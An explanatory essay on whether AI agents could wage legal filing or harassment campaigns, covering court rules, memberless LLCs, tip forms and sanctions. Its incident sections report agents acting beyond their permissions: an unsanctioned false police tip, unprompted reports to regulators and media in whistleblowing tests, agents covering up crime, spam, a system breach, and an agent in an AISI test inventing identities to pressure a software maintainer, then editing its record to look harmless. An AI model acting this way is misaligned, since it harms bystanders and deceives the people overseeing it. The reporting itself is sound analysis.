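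Judges have little patience for AI speakers at hearings. In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself, played a New York appeals court a video of an AI-generated man presenting his argument. A judge stopped it within seconds, after learning that the speaker wasn't real. But federal judges decide many motions without a hearing, so a self-represented plaintiff can cause a lot of work before having to appear in person.

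### Why only human beings get fee waivers

In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that only a human being can get a court filing fee waived for inability to pay. The waiver statute covers any "person" who can't pay, and federal statutes usually count companies and associations as persons. The waiver had been requested by a council of prison inmates, which sued because officials stopped giving free tobacco to inmates who couldn't afford it. The council had no money because the warden didn't let it hold any.

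Justice David Souter, who wrote the majority opinion, found four clues in the statute:

- It lets a court ask a lawyer to represent an applicant but doesn't require it, which suggests that Congress expected many applicants to represent themselves. Companies can't.
- It refers to "poverty," which is a human condition. Courts ask whether the applicant could pay and still afford the necessities of life.
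- It requires an affidavit, and an artificial entity can't take an oath.
- It contains no test for when an entity is too poor to pay, or when its owners should pay instead.

The affidavit is the most relevant of these to AI. Souter reasoned that the threat of a perjury charge deters false claims of poverty. An officer who lied on a company's behalf could still face prosecution, but Souter called this a "second-best" solution because the law doesn't normally rely on punishing individual agents to deter a company's misconduct. If a program controlled the company and no officer swore to the affidavit, there would be no officer to prosecute.

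Under the ruling, a company must pay $405,000 to open 1,000 federal lawsuits. A person with no money could ask for a fee waiver each time, but a judge would then screen each complaint.

### Companies must hire a lawyer

A company would solve an agent's first two problems, because it has the capacity to sue and can own property and lose money. It can also sue over someone else's injury by buying the claim, as debt buyers do with unpaid accounts.

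But a company can't appear "personally." Under *Rowland*, a corporation "may appear in the federal courts only through licensed counsel," which has been the law for about two centuries. The rule also covers other organizations, and in *Robinson v. Jewell* a federal court applied it to an Indian tribe. Justice Souter's opinion in *Rowland* identified only two federal decisions that had let a non-lawyer represent an entity, one involving a partnership and the other a company with a single shareholder. Other courts had not followed either decision.

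Acting through a company therefore brings back much of the expense that language models removed. Without a lawyer, 1,000 separate federal lawsuits would cost about $410,500, including a generous budget for AI research and redrafting. If a lawyer charging $300 an hour spent one hour reviewing and signing each complaint, the total would be $710,500. The filer would also have to find a lawyer willing to risk their license by signing 1,000 complaints after an hour's review of each. Debt collectors find lawyers to sign in bulk, but their complaints are short and most defendants never respond.

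The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, accusing ChatGPT of practicing law without a license, according to National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026). Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024 and given up any right to sue again. About a year later, she showed ChatGPT her lawyer's explanation of why she couldn't reopen the case and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to Nippon Life, ChatGPT agreed with her. She fired her lawyers, tried to reopen the case and added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. The insurer attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT.

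These are one side's allegations. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* says the suit appears to be among the first to accuse an AI company directly of unauthorized practice. Even if Nippon Life wins, people like Dela Torre will keep their right to file their own papers. A ruling against OpenAI would pressure chatbot companies to limit the help they give, including to people with good claims.

### Could software control a company with no people in it?

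Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American company law already allows this. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs largely as they like in a contract known as an operating agreement. It has three steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
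3. The founder gives the company some property and resigns, leaving it without members.

Under a model statute that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the statute doesn't list it among the provisions that an agreement can't change. The program would then control a company that has legal rights, though the program itself would still have none. In another version, two LLCs own each other, so neither is ever without a member.

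Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern misread the statutes, and Bayern defended his position in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). The strongest objection is that legislators who let owners customize their companies assumed there would be owners. A judge could well refuse to treat a gap in a list as permission for something as strange as a company with no owners. No court appears to have ruled on such a company.

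The law professor Lynn LoPucki agreed with Bayern and found this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that software-controlled companies would be well suited to crime because there would be nobody to imprison. He doubted that states could stop them, because states compete for registration fees and seldom ask who really controls a company. If one state banned these companies, a founder could register in another.

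LoPucki's point about secrecy has become stronger since March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. Banks are a partial safeguard because they generally have to identify the people who own or control a company before opening an account. A company without an account would have trouble paying fees or lawyers.

Neither argument changes the requirement in *Rowland* that a company have a licensed lawyer in federal court, whether or not it has members. That lawyer would have to decide whether a program can validly give a client's instructions. At most, Bayern's method could distance a harasser from the lawsuits, because no owner's name would be on the company. An ordinary shell company with a human owner already provides much of that distance.

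### State laws against AI personhood

Several states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognizing AI as a legal person in 2024.

These laws block an agent from suing in its own name, which it already couldn't do. On their face they don't address Bayern's argument, because the legal person is the LLC, not the program that runs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by prohibiting AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

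Other lawmakers have been more open to the idea. Wyoming has allowed LLCs to describe themselves as "algorithmically managed" since 2021. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not propose such a status.

### Small-claims courts

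The lawyer requirement is much weaker in small-claims courts. California generally keeps lawyers out of small-claims hearings. A corporation there appears through an employee, officer or director, who must hold that position for some purpose besides representing it in small-claims court. A company run by software therefore couldn't appoint a stranger just to attend. With a few exceptions, nobody may bring more than two claims above $2,500 in a year.

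In England and Wales, a company called JustClaim lets AI agents prepare small claims. A user tells an agent who owes them money and why. The agent collects the missing facts and sends them to JustClaim, which gives the user a link. The user reads the claim, signs a statement that it is true and pays the fees. JustClaim then posts the form to the court. This description comes from the company, but the division of labor is plausible.

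If reading and signing each claim took five minutes, one person could approve 96 claims in an eight-hour day. Each claim would still need its own fee and a defendant who allegedly owes the money. Automation mainly saves the claimant work in preparing claims, and anyone who contests one still has to prepare a defense.

### People who lend their names

A single cooperative person can supply the capacity to sue, the signature, the oath and the appearance in court, but not an injury they haven't suffered, so a mass filer can't simply recruit strangers. The church members who sued over Elvira Lobato's article in Brazil could each at least claim that it had offended them personally.

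Some people don't know that their names are being used, as happened to Ron Johnson in True the Vote's challenges to Georgia voters. It also happened to Alan Cooper, who had looked after a cabin in Minnesota for a lawyer named John Steele. Steele worked with Paul Hansmeier in an operation known as Prenda Law, which used shell companies as plaintiffs to sue people for allegedly downloading pornography, then collected settlements from those who wanted to avoid embarrassment. In 2013 a federal judge in Los Angeles found that the lawyers had stolen Cooper's identity and put his forged signature on a copyright document. Steele and Hansmeier both eventually went to prison for fraud.

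The requirement that companies hire a lawyer didn't stop this scheme, because lawyers were running it. It began to fail when Cooper learned that his name had been used and his own lawyer alerted a court. Courts don't usually verify a litigant's identity when they receive a complaint, so they are more likely to discover a false name later, when the supposed plaintiff has to testify, answer questions or receive money.

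### Has an AI agent sued anyone?

Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, is the plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta that several outlets attributed in November 2026 to Meta's own AI agent. He had given an agent called Baby Mia, which runs on Meta's Muse platform, access to his company's Facebook pages, and Meta suspended the pages. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* reports that he is seeking that amount in a county court and that the agent helped prepare the paperwork. The agent also complained to two federal regulators on his behalf.

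etailment's *Metas KI-Agent Baby Mia verklagt Meta auf 75.000 Dollar* (2026) credits the agent with filing the suit itself. The accounts may differ only over who submitted the documents, since the claim belongs to Thomas either way. etailment adds that Thomas agreed to a privacy release so that a senator's office could help him, and that the form listed Baby Mia as a person to keep informed. An agent's name can evidently get onto an official form if nobody checks whether it belongs to a human being.

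In February 2026, VnExpress' *Moltbook* reported that an agent from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had sued a human in Orange County, North Carolina, through a next friend. Kenh14's *Một AI khởi kiện con người ra tòa* put the claim at $100 for unpaid work. Both accounts are second-hand, and no court record has confirmed them. *Moltbook* (2026), in the trade publication Artificial Lawyer, dismissed the apparent lawsuit as a stunt.

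Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* shows a betting market with $663,000 in trades. The market would pay out if anyone filed a lawsuit naming a Moltbook agent as the plaintiff, even if the court later struck it for lack of capacity, so someone could have made money by betting on such a lawsuit and then filing it. Some trades valued a "yes" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders were evidently confident that a filing would count. However, a court's stamp on the complaint would prove only that someone had submitted it.

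### Filings that need no named person

Outside the courts, the requirements fall away quickly:

| Filing | Who can send it | Signature or oath | Fee | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lawsuit by a person | Someone with an injury of their own | Signature | $405, or nothing with a waiver | At any hearing |
| Federal lawsuit by a company | A company with an injury of its own | A lawyer's signature | $405 | A lawyer at any hearing |
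| California small claim | A person or company with a claim | Signature under penalty of perjury | Usually $30 to $75 | The claimant or an employee |
| Federal discrimination charge | The worker or someone acting for them | Oath | None | Sometimes an interview |
| CFPB complaint | The consumer or a representative | Confirmation that the facts are true | None | None |
| Federal records request | Almost any person or company | Usually none | Usually none | None |
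| Anonymous tip | Anyone | None | None | None |

A company can make a federal records request without a lawyer, so a company controlled by software could too. Either would need a lawyer to sue if the agency refused. Courts have held that only the requester named on a request can sue over a refusal, so nobody could enforce a request made in an AI agent's name, though a busy office might answer it.

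When someone requests their own file, the agency usually asks for proof of identity or a declaration under penalty of perjury, because it has to make sure it isn't giving private information to a stranger. Agencies have less reason to ask for this when someone requests a budget or a contract.

Tips have the fewest legal requirements. On July 18, 2026, an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including the department's page for tips. The agent wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

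Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that the agent left the name and contact fields blank. The site accepted the form anyway. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), the tip never reached the police, and the department found it marked as spam in the site's records.

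The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* calls this the first known case of a rogue AI trying to send authorities a bogus tip. The agent had no chosen target and came across the page by chance, so this was not lawfare. But nobody approved the submission, and no rule about names, signatures or fees prevented it. Anthropic discovered it more than two months later, and the police learned of it only when the company told them.

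Forms that require more information filter out more of these submissions. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website, and that officials did not consider them.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had an agent run a small vending business in its offices, and the agent drafted an email reporting a $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Staff were monitoring its outgoing messages and did not let the email go, according to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*. The FBI accepts reports from anyone, so the company's monitoring was the only safeguard against sending this one.

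It can also be unclear who is responsible for a tip that no person chose to send. A person commits the federal crime of making a false statement only if they know the statement is false, and an AI agent's owner who was unaware of the tip did not know that. In an August 2026 post on the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick discusses a Ninth Circuit ruling on a similar question in hacking law. The court held that a person, not the AI agent, accesses a computer in the legal sense. It can still be hard to work out which person that is.

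### Who can claim a whistleblower award

The rules for awards are much stricter than the rules for tips. Under the federal securities statute, a whistleblower is an individual, or two or more acting together, and the SEC's rules exclude companies. The person must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. They can stay anonymous at first only if they act through a lawyer, and they must reveal their identity before the SEC pays them.

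Bayern's memberless LLC could therefore send the SEC a tip but could never collect an award. A person who used an agent to search company accounts for fraud could collect one, as long as they made the declaration themselves. These checks don't affect someone who sends tips only to cause trouble, because they don't need to claim an award.

The False Claims Act lets private parties, including companies, sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of any money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. But appeals courts have required even individuals to hire a lawyer for these suits, because the underlying claim belongs to the government and a person without a law license can't represent anyone else.

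## How much of a filing campaign an AI agent can carry out

Someone who wants to wear down a target with lawsuits has to choose the target, find facts about it, select a court, draft and file the papers, track deadlines, answer the other side's motions, appear at hearings and pay the fees. Anonymous tips require no further work from the sender once they are submitted.

Researchers have tested AI agents on parts of a filing campaign, but not on a whole one. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of false statements by legal agents, notes that the reliability of such agents over many steps "remains largely uncharacterized." For some tasks, the best evidence comes from tests in other fields, such as having an agent run a simulated shop.

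### Choosing a target, finding facts and selecting a forum

Choosing a target takes no skill, and the person directing an agent will normally name one. Finding facts is harder. An agent can search public records, but lists made by matching records can contain many mistakes, as the voter challenges in Georgia showed. An agent can also make facts up, as one did in its false tip to the Philadelphia police. An invented detail matters much less to a harasser than to an honest claimant, whose case it can ruin.

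To choose a forum, an agent has to know who may file where, about what and by when. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests this kind of knowledge indirectly, with questions about the rules of SNAP, the US food-aid program. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, and Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model was good enough to trust for this guidance. Vals AI has since retired the test because performance had saturated, so newer models presumably do better. An agent that filed in the wrong court would probably lose the case, but the defendant would still have to pay a lawyer to raise the objection.

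### Drafting papers and answering motions

In *LegalWorld* (2026), an agent acts as the lawyer in a simulated civil lawsuit, from the first consultation through the complaint, the defense, the trial and an appeal. The agent's output at each stage carries over to the next, according to *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same simulation. A mistake in the complaint can therefore cause problems in the appeal.

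The researchers scored six models on eight skills. The drafting skills include naming the right parties and setting out the claim, the facts and the evidence. The advocacy skills include keeping a consistent position and using the evidence in argument. All six models did worse at advocacy than at drafting. Another language model graded much of the writing and may have scored prose like its own too highly.

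This result fits Chief Judge Beetlestone's experience of AI-written replies that undermine the litigant's case. But a bad reply still takes time to read. *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026) reports that Graciela Dela Torre, whose former insurer is now suing OpenAI, submitted about four dozen court filings in just over a year. The filings had odd fonts and "scales of justice" emojis in the headers, and one citation was garbled.

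### Why legal reasoning tests don't measure lawyering

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model serves someone without a lawyer. For a benchmark question, a legal expert has typically already selected the relevant facts, put them in a sensible order and made clear what stage the case has reached. A person without a lawyer starts with a long and perhaps angry story, which may leave out a crucial date.

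Benchmarks measure the most a model can do with good input, which Lou and Shin call the upper bound. Access to justice depends on the lower bound, which is how the model performs with the input laypeople actually give it.

Lou and Shin cite two kinds of evidence that the gap is large. In an experiment with a mock court website, retired judges rated claims drafted by laypeople below those lawyers drafted from the same facts, though there were exceptions both ways. Research on language models in general has found that they make poorer use of facts in the middle of a long prompt. One study they cite found that when a user leaves out necessary information, models make an assumption without saying so 41.1% of the time. Another found that training a model to reason better made it an average of 24% worse at declining to answer when it should. If that is right, scores on legal benchmarks could rise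 while laypeople get no better help.

Lou and Shin also ran a small experiment on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. They added typos to the questions or mixed in sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell for all three models, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin call this "far from definitive evidence." The evidence is limited because the models were small OpenAI ones that are now well out of date, and because a model can't ask for a missing fact on a multiple-choice test.

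The argument is still good, but it matters more for honest claimants than for harassers, because a harasser doesn't need a complaint good enough to win, only one that the target can't ignore.

### Keeping a campaign going for months

The best evidence on long tasks comes from simulated businesses. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, put models in charge of a vending machine for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made more money on average than a human did in a single attempt. But results varied widely between runs, and every model tended to stop selling eventually.

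The usual cause was a mistake about timing. A supplier would email an expected delivery date, and on that date the agent would try to stock the machine before the goods had arrived. It then treated the resulting error as a crisis, when it could have waited a few hours. A similar mistake would be serious in a lawsuit, where a defendant's 21 days to respond run from the actual delivery of the papers. An agent that assumed delivery on the expected date would count from the wrong day.

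Those models are old, but *AutoVend* (October 2026) suggests that the problem has not disappeared. In its test, one agent manages 20 vending machines that share a warehouse. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of rules for controlling stock. This suggests that whoever runs an agent can reduce the problem by leaving routine matters to ordinary software, such as a calendar program that reliably tracks deadlines.

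Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety testing, describes a test closer to a filing campaign, which evaluated whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. A version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation." The released version refused to take part. Filing complaints may be easier than running an influence campaign, because a complaint uses up staff time even if nobody believes it.

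Errors matter much more in one long case than in many short ones. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of finishing a 30-step lawsuit without a mistake is about 55%. A much worse agent, right only 90% of the time, would still get about 590 out of 1,000 five-step tips right. An agent that can't be trusted with a single lawsuit could therefore be good enough to flood a tip line.

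### Submitting, appearing and paying

An agent can act only through the systems someone has connected it to, as Artificial Lawyer points out. Once connected, it can send many messages nobody asked for. In January 2026, the software engineer Chris Boyd gave an agent built with the free program OpenClaw access to his text messages. Boyd said it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

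The receiving system can require a person's approval, though Philadelphia's tip form did not. JustClaim returns an error to any agent that tries to submit a small claim without human sign-off, and it doesn't let agents enter card details. The company also plans to let agents prepare complaint letters to the Financial Ombudsman.

Paying is technically simple for an agent with access to a bank card, but the money belongs to somebody and the payment leaves a record.

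Of all the tasks in a filing campaign, agents are furthest from appearing in court, because judges won't hear them. People who use AI have to speak for themselves. Daniel Jensen, a THC product distributor in a contract dispute with a retailer, used AI to prepare his case and then gave his own opening statement to a jury in Georgia, according to the ABA Journal. A chatbot can help someone like Jensen prepare for several trials, but he can attend only one at a time.

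### Models that contacted the authorities in tests

In May 2025, Anthropic published a transcript in which Claude Opus 4 reported its simulated employer, a drug company, to the government. The model was working as an assistant with an email tool, and had standing instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and follow its conscience. After a simulated user asked it a simple question that had little to do with fraud, the model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. Before the user could intervene, it emailed the Food and Drug Administration and a federal inspector general, and copied the SEC and the news organization ProPublica.

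Anthropic saw the most extreme actions when it told the model to take initiative, and similar but somewhat milder ones when the instructions were subtler. The model took these actions only when it also had access to tools and evidence of serious wrongdoing.

Anthropic used a program to search 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. The program found 58 for Claude Opus 4 (14%), 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4 (9%). Only some of these actions would have been reports to outsiders. The counts depend on which situations Anthropic chose to test, so they don't measure how often the models would act this way in ordinary use.

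Other companies' models behaved similarly in SnitchBench, a test whose results the British software developer Simon Willison described in May 2025. In one scenario, models had email and company logs and were told to act boldly. On average, the nine models contacted the government 77.8% of the time and the media 18.9% of the time.

| Model | Contacted the government | Contacted the media |
|---|---|---|
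| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 100% | 24% |
| Grok 3 mini | 100% | about 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | just under 75% | about 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | just under 75% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 45% | 0% |
| o4-mini | just over 25% | 0% |

In both tests, the model had strong evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic warned that an agent could make a mistaken report if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. *Vending-Bench* shows that an agent's own errors can also lead to a mistaken report. One agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote to the FBI about a $2 fee because it wrongly believed that it had closed its business. The agent in Anthropic's offices also tried to write to the FBI about a $2 fee.

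Another agent, running on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, accused a supplier of keeping its money without sending the goods, although they had arrived. It emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action first within 30 days and eventually within one second, and demanded $30,926.50. This looks the most like lawfare of all these test results because the agent kept pressing the same target. But it came from an old model's mistake in a simulation, and the agent only threatened to file.

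Agents can also protect wrongdoers. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes agents that covered up fraud and violent crime when the company's interests conflicted with the law. It also criticizes tests by OpenAI and the research group Apollo. Two of these tests checked whether a model would secretly report evidence of crime to Chinese or American authorities, but the testers never specified whether it should.

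Newer models may be less prone to act without permission, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic says Opus 5 got the best scores of any Anthropic model so far on an automated audit of behavior. The audit covers many kinds of misconduct, so the overall score doesn't measure how often Opus 5 would report a user.

Some researchers want machines to report wrongdoing, within limits. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes giving machines a role it describes as closer to auditing. It does not settle who would be liable for a wrongful report or whether European whistleblower law protects a person who delegates the reporting to an agent.

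### An agent that invented people to press a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent created several false identities and used them to pressure a real person. No other known incident outside a simulation comes closer to an agent mounting a campaign against someone, though this was not a legal filing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described the incident in its *Incident Report*, published that August.

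AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used identities it had invented to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

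AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent examples.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, but agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings, or how far the agent treated the people it contacted as part of a fictional test.

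The false identities matter because a shortage of willing participants limited earlier filing campaigns. Invented people were enough to open accounts on a software website and would be enough for many tip forms, but not for a court that required the plaintiff to appear.

The maintainer was in the way of a task the agent was trying to finish, and nobody had named him or her as a target. Lawfare could start the same way. As a speculative example, an agent told to get a bad review removed might complain to a regulator about the reviewer. An operator who never intended to harass anyone would not think to forbid such a complaint.

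### Directed by a person, helped by people or alone

In nearly all the known cases, a person directed the AI. Zhong, Sauve, Dela Torre and Jensen each had their own grievance and chose whom to sue. The same is true of Joe Thomas's suit against Meta, although news reports gave his agent much of the credit.

An AI could also choose the target and rely on willing people to sign, pay and appear. The supposed lawsuit by a Moltbook agent would be an example if it were genuine. But according to Fortune (2026), a security researcher says there is no way to verify whether a Moltbook post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. According to Artificial Lawyer, people also give their Moltbook agents personas and want them to appear independent. The idea for the lawsuit could easily have come from a person.

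There is no documented case of an AI acting alone to wear down a chosen target with filings. The false tip in Philadelphia had no chosen target, and the agent in AISI's test pursued a real person but filed nothing.

Such a case could go unnoticed. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the Philadelphia tip, even though it was looking at its own agents. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so there may be no company checking what those agents do. An agency that receives an anonymous tip usually can't tell whether a person or a program sent it.

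### Would cheap drafting and open forums be enough?

One view is that an agent can burden a target without winning or doing every task in a campaign. Many agencies and records offices accept filings without a fee, a signature or an appearance, and agents can already draft such filings and submit them through web forms. Even when people direct the filings, the cost worries companies. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, defense lawyers say that the volume of AI-assisted filings keeps growing and advise companies to assess each claim early to control costs.

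The opposing view is that fees, identity checks, hearings and traceability keep people involved. A person has to pay for a lawsuit, sign it and answer the judge's questions, and the court can punish that person. For example, a Missouri appeals court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, according to Georgetown Law.

Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm." Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a nonprofit is relying on this law in a suit against OpenAI, whose agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." If courts apply the law as written, a person whose agent harassed someone with filings could not defend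 against a lawsuit by saying that the agent chose the target.

The second view is right about lawsuits, although a harasser who signs, pays and appears in person can leave the rest to an agent. It is much weaker for tips and records requests. Traceability also helps only after someone has noticed and investigated a campaign. California's law doesn't help a target who can't find out whose agent it was.

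The filings an AI agent can send alone mostly burden the offices that receive them, not private targets. An agent could therefore overwhelm a small government agency more easily than it could ruin a company. Among private targets, the most exposed are people such as nurses, whose regulators may require them to answer an anonymous accusation.

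## How courts and agencies limit mass filing

Judges can fine a litigant for a bad filing, make him ask permission before he files again, or screen his papers before anyone has to answer them. How well each measure works depends on who is filing. Consider three cases:

- a man with little money and a sound claim, such as the one with a stranger's debt on his credit report
- a person who keeps filing after he has lost, as Donald Sauve did
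- a campaign in which 200 people each sue the same small company once, with complaints that a chatbot has worded differently

### Fines and cost orders

Federal judges punish bad filings mainly under Rule 11, which requires filings to be signed. The signer certifies that the filing has a legal and factual basis and isn't meant to harass anyone, cause delay or run up the other side's costs. A defendant who wants sanctions must send the plaintiff the motion 21 days before filing it, and can't file it if the plaintiff withdraws the challenged filing in that time. California has the same 21-day period, according to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law*, and its judges may impose only the sanctions needed to deter a repetition.

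Rule 11's 21-day waiting period gives an honest person time to correct a mistake, but cheap drafting makes it easy to exploit. A harasser can withdraw a motion on the 20th day and replace it with another that cost him $0.30. By then the defendant has paid a lawyer to read the first motion and write a request for sanctions. A judge who acts without a request doesn't have to wait, but she can then only fine the plaintiff, not make him pay the defendant's legal fees.

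Judges have mostly been lenient with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counts at least 13 New York state cases in a year in which judges sanctioned or warned filers over false citations and similar errors. Six involved people representing themselves, and judges did not fine them heavily. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal judge in Oklahoma refused to cancel Oscar Brownfield's $500 fine, despite his argument that precedent gives people without lawyers more leniency.

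A $500 fine would cost the man with the credit report 25 hours' pay at $20 an hour, possibly for trusting one false citation. It would do little to deter a persistent litigant who has no money to collect, or a campaign whose participants each plan to file only once. The campaign's organizer may escape the fine altogether, because Rule 11 covers lawyers, law firms and parties, and an organizer doesn't have to be any of these.

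A judge needs evidence of purpose to punish someone for filing to harass, and the filer's conversations with a chatbot could supply it. A plaintiff who asked for "ten motions that will be expensive to answer" would come close to admitting that purpose. But courts disagree about whether an opponent may see such conversations. Bloomberg Government describes two federal rulings from February 2026. A New York judge held that a defendant couldn't keep his exchanges with Claude private, because the chatbot wasn't a lawyer and no lawyer had told him to use it. A Michigan judge let a plaintiff without a lawyer keep her ChatGPT material private because it was part of her own preparation for the case.

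The simplest penalty is to disregard the faulty part of a filing. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit refused to consider some of the claims in a citizenship case because the brief never cited the record and its case citations were "systematically defective," according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*. On the same day, an Arizona appeals court struck out one apparently false quotation and imposed no fine. Neither court attributed the errors to AI. This penalty takes a judge very little time once someone has found the error, but finding it takes most of the effort.

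### Orders that require permission to file

Dupré's *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts, Attorneys Say* describes a Florida couple who sued their homeowners' association in early 2025 over a few hundred dollars in fees. They were soon filing five, ten or 12 AI-written papers a day. They accused the association and its lawyers of racketeering and filed state bar complaints against individual lawyers. When one law firm asked for their prompts, they refused, saying they were developing a "proprietary" AI system that they planned to turn into a business.

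The court eventually dismissed their claims with prejudice, which means the couple can't bring them again. But such a dismissal doesn't stop people from suing over something else or sending more complaints to the bar.

A court can go further and restrict a litigant's right to file without a lawyer. In July 2026 a Florida appeals court ordered a litigant named Gouldy to explain why it shouldn't bar her from filing there without one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Considering Whether Litigant Should Be Barred from Further Self-Represented Filings* (2026). She had sued her opponents' lawyer after an estate dispute. Her appeal brief raised 15 issues and included a nonexistent case and fabricated quotations, and she had already received two warnings about frivolous filings. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports that in November another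 litigant, a former lawyer with a fraud conviction, lost the right to file for himself in his case. Many of his papers were AI-generated.

California has a formal procedure. Under its Code of Civil Procedure, the grounds for declaring someone a vexatious litigant include having done any of these things without a lawyer:

- lost at least five cases in seven years, not counting small claims
- repeatedly tried to reopen a dispute with a defendant who had already won
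- repeatedly filed meritless papers, or used other frivolous tactics, within a single case

A judge can then forbid the person to start new cases without a lawyer unless the presiding judge gives permission. To get it, the person must have a case that appears to have merit and isn't meant to harass or delay. The state's courts share a list of these people so that clerks can turn their papers away. According to Law360, that list and those in Texas and Florida have been growing much faster than in 2022. A defendant in a case already under way can ask the judge to make a vexatious litigant deposit money toward the defendant's expenses.

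The five-loss test works slowly against someone who files lawsuits with a chatbot. He can file 20 in a week, but a loss doesn't count until it is final. If each suit takes six months to dismiss and another year to appeal, he stays off the list for a year and a half. A judge can apply the test for meritless papers much sooner, because it requires only one case. That test would probably have covered the Florida couple within weeks.

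The five-loss test can also apply to people who have had only a few disputes, because California courts count an appeal as a separate case. A tenant who loses a lawsuit against her landlord and then loses the appeal has two of the five losses.

Federal judges have no statutory definition of a vexatious litigant and rely on a general power to issue orders that protect their work. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), the federal appeals court for the western states set four conditions for requiring a litigant to get permission before filing. The judge must give the litigant notice and a chance to respond, compile a record of his filings, find that they are frivolous or harassing, and write an order no broader than the problem. Meeting these conditions takes time, and someone must then read each request for permission. Such an order helps defendants more than the court, because they don't have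 to answer a case until a judge lets it go ahead. The order to shred Sauve's future papers saves the court from reading them, but the court might also destroy a sound claim if he ever files one.

These limits don't affect a campaign in which each person files only once. A court's order also doesn't bind agencies, so someone barred from suing a nurse can still report her to her licensing board.

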